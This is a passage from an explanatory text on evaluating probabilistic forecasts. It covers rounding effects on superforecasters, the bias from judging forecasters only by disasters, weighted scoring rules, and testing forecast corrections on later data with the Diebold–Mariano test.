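Rounding reduced the superforecasters' accuracy most at the extremes. It made their Brier score 86% worse on average when their forecasts were in the top or bottom seventh of the scale, compared with 2% worse for forecasts near 50%. This also explains why rounding to the official scale reduced their accuracy much less than rounding to seven equal levels did. Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that the accuracy gains from precise numbers were especially large for very rare events.

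For the whole group, rounding the extreme forecasts made the average Brier score 3.4% worse but slightly improved the score on the median question. It improved the average log score by 1.1% and the median by 7.5%. These log figures understate the benefit of avoiding certainty, because Friedman and colleagues had already changed forecasts of 0% and 100%, which were 19% of the total, to 1% and 99%.

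Rounding extreme forecasts loses information by removing the difference between 90% and 99%, but it helps overconfident people by lowering every forecast above 93%. Lowering 100% to 93% improves the Brier score if more than 3.6% of those forecasts are wrong, and ordinary volunteers in the same project were wrong 16% of the time when they claimed certainty. Superforecasters lost far more from rounding than they gained, so their extreme forecasts must have been much more reliable. A fitted correction is better than rounding for both groups because it can lower a 99% forecast while keeping it above 90%.

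Friedman and colleagues rounded the forecasts after people had made them, so they didn't test how people would forecast if they could use only words or a few levels. The forecasts were made an average of 76 days before the question closed, so the results may not apply to forecasts several years ahead.

### Judging forecasters only by disasters

People often examine forecasts only after something terrible has happened. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, which killed 309 people. In 2012, a court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter for not warning the public. Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

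Judging forecasts only by the years when disaster struck rewards anyone who always predicts disaster. Suppose recessions happen in five years out of 100. A calibrated economist forecasts a 5% chance every year, and an alarmist forecasts 90%. In the five recession years, the alarmist has an average Brier score (lower is better) of 0.01, compared with 0.90 for the calibrated economist. Over all 100 years, the alarmist's score is 0.77 and the calibrated economist's is 0.05.

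Lerch and colleagues found the same reversal in a simulation with 10,000 outcomes. A "perfect" forecaster knew everything that could be known in advance about each outcome. An "extremist" knew the same but added 2.5 to every forecast, a very large error when the outcomes had a standard deviation of 1. The scores are a continuous version of the ranked probability score, where lower is better:

| Forecaster | All outcomes | Only outcomes in the top 5% |
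|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Always gives the long-run distribution | 0.57 | 1.48 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 |

The effect was strongest when outcomes were hard to predict. The perfect forecaster scored better even on the extreme outcomes when its information was good enough.

Giving extreme outcomes extra weight causes a milder version of the same problem. If a proper score is multiplied by a weight that depends on the outcome, forecasters score best on average by multiplying their beliefs by the weights and rescaling them to add up to 100%. Suppose an economist sees a 10% chance of inflation above 4%. If the score counts double when inflation is above 4%, the economist's best report is 0.2/(0.9 + 0.2), or about 18%. If only the years with inflation above 4% count, the best report is 100%.

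The solution is to score every forecast, including those for uneventful years, but to concentrate on the probabilities that matter. For ordered categories, you can average the yes-or-no Brier penalties only at the high boundaries, such as "above 4%" and "above 5%". This score is proper, and in the simulation the perfect forecaster came first and the extremist far behind under a continuous version of it. However, in most of the tests Lerch and colleagues report, such scores were no better than ordinary ones for detecting which of two forecasts was better.

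Selecting cases by the forecaster's stated probability is also safe. Checking how often 99% forecasts fail is a fair test because it includes the successes, while collecting famous surprises and asking how confident people had been is unfair because it leaves them out.

### Testing a correction on later data

A correction fitted to past forecasts will usually look good on those forecasts. A fair test is to fit the correction to an earlier period, leave it unchanged, and compare the original and corrected forecasts on later questions. This also shows whether the forecaster's errors have changed. Such changes are why corrections that would have helped economists' long-range forecasts in hindsight often failed in practice. If you try ten corrections on the later period and keep the best, you need another period to test it.

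Suppose your correction lowers 99% forecasts to 95%, and you test it on 100 later forecasts using the log score. It worsens the score by 0.041 for each forecast that succeeds and improves it by 1.61 for each that fails, so it improves the total if at least three fail. If the true failure rate is 5%, there is a 12% chance of two or fewer failures, which would make a good correction look harmful. If the true rate is 1%, there is an 8% chance of three or more failures, which would make an unnecessary correction look helpful. With only 20 forecasts and a true failure rate of 5%, the good correction looks harmful 36% of the time.

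Economists often use the Diebold–Mariano test to judge whether a difference in scores could be luck. You subtract one forecast's score from the other's on each occasion, then calculate:

t = √n × (average difference)/(standard deviation of the differences)

A t-statistic beyond about ±2 is unlikely to arise by chance. If a correction improves the log score by an average of 0.02 per question, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.15, 50 questions give t = 0.94, which is weak evidence. You would need about 220 questions to reach t = 2.

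This calculation assumes that the differences are independent. If someone forecasts inflation a year ahead every quarter, one oil shock can affect four forecasts in a row, so Lerch and colleagues use a version of the test that allows for the overlap. Bracher and colleagues warn that no version is widely accepted for forecasts covering many places at once, such as influenza forecasts for 50 states. Friedman and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by averaging the forecasts on each question, so each question counted only once.

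Later data can also influence a test indirectly. Osthus (2022), in *Fast and accurate influenza forecasting in the United States with Inferno*, tested a new model on the 2018–19 season using parameters estimated only from earlier seasons. The model would have come second in that year's FluSight competition. But Osthus had based its design on Dante, which won that competition. The choice of design therefore used information from the test season, so the result may overstate how well the model would have done if Osthus had entered it at the time.
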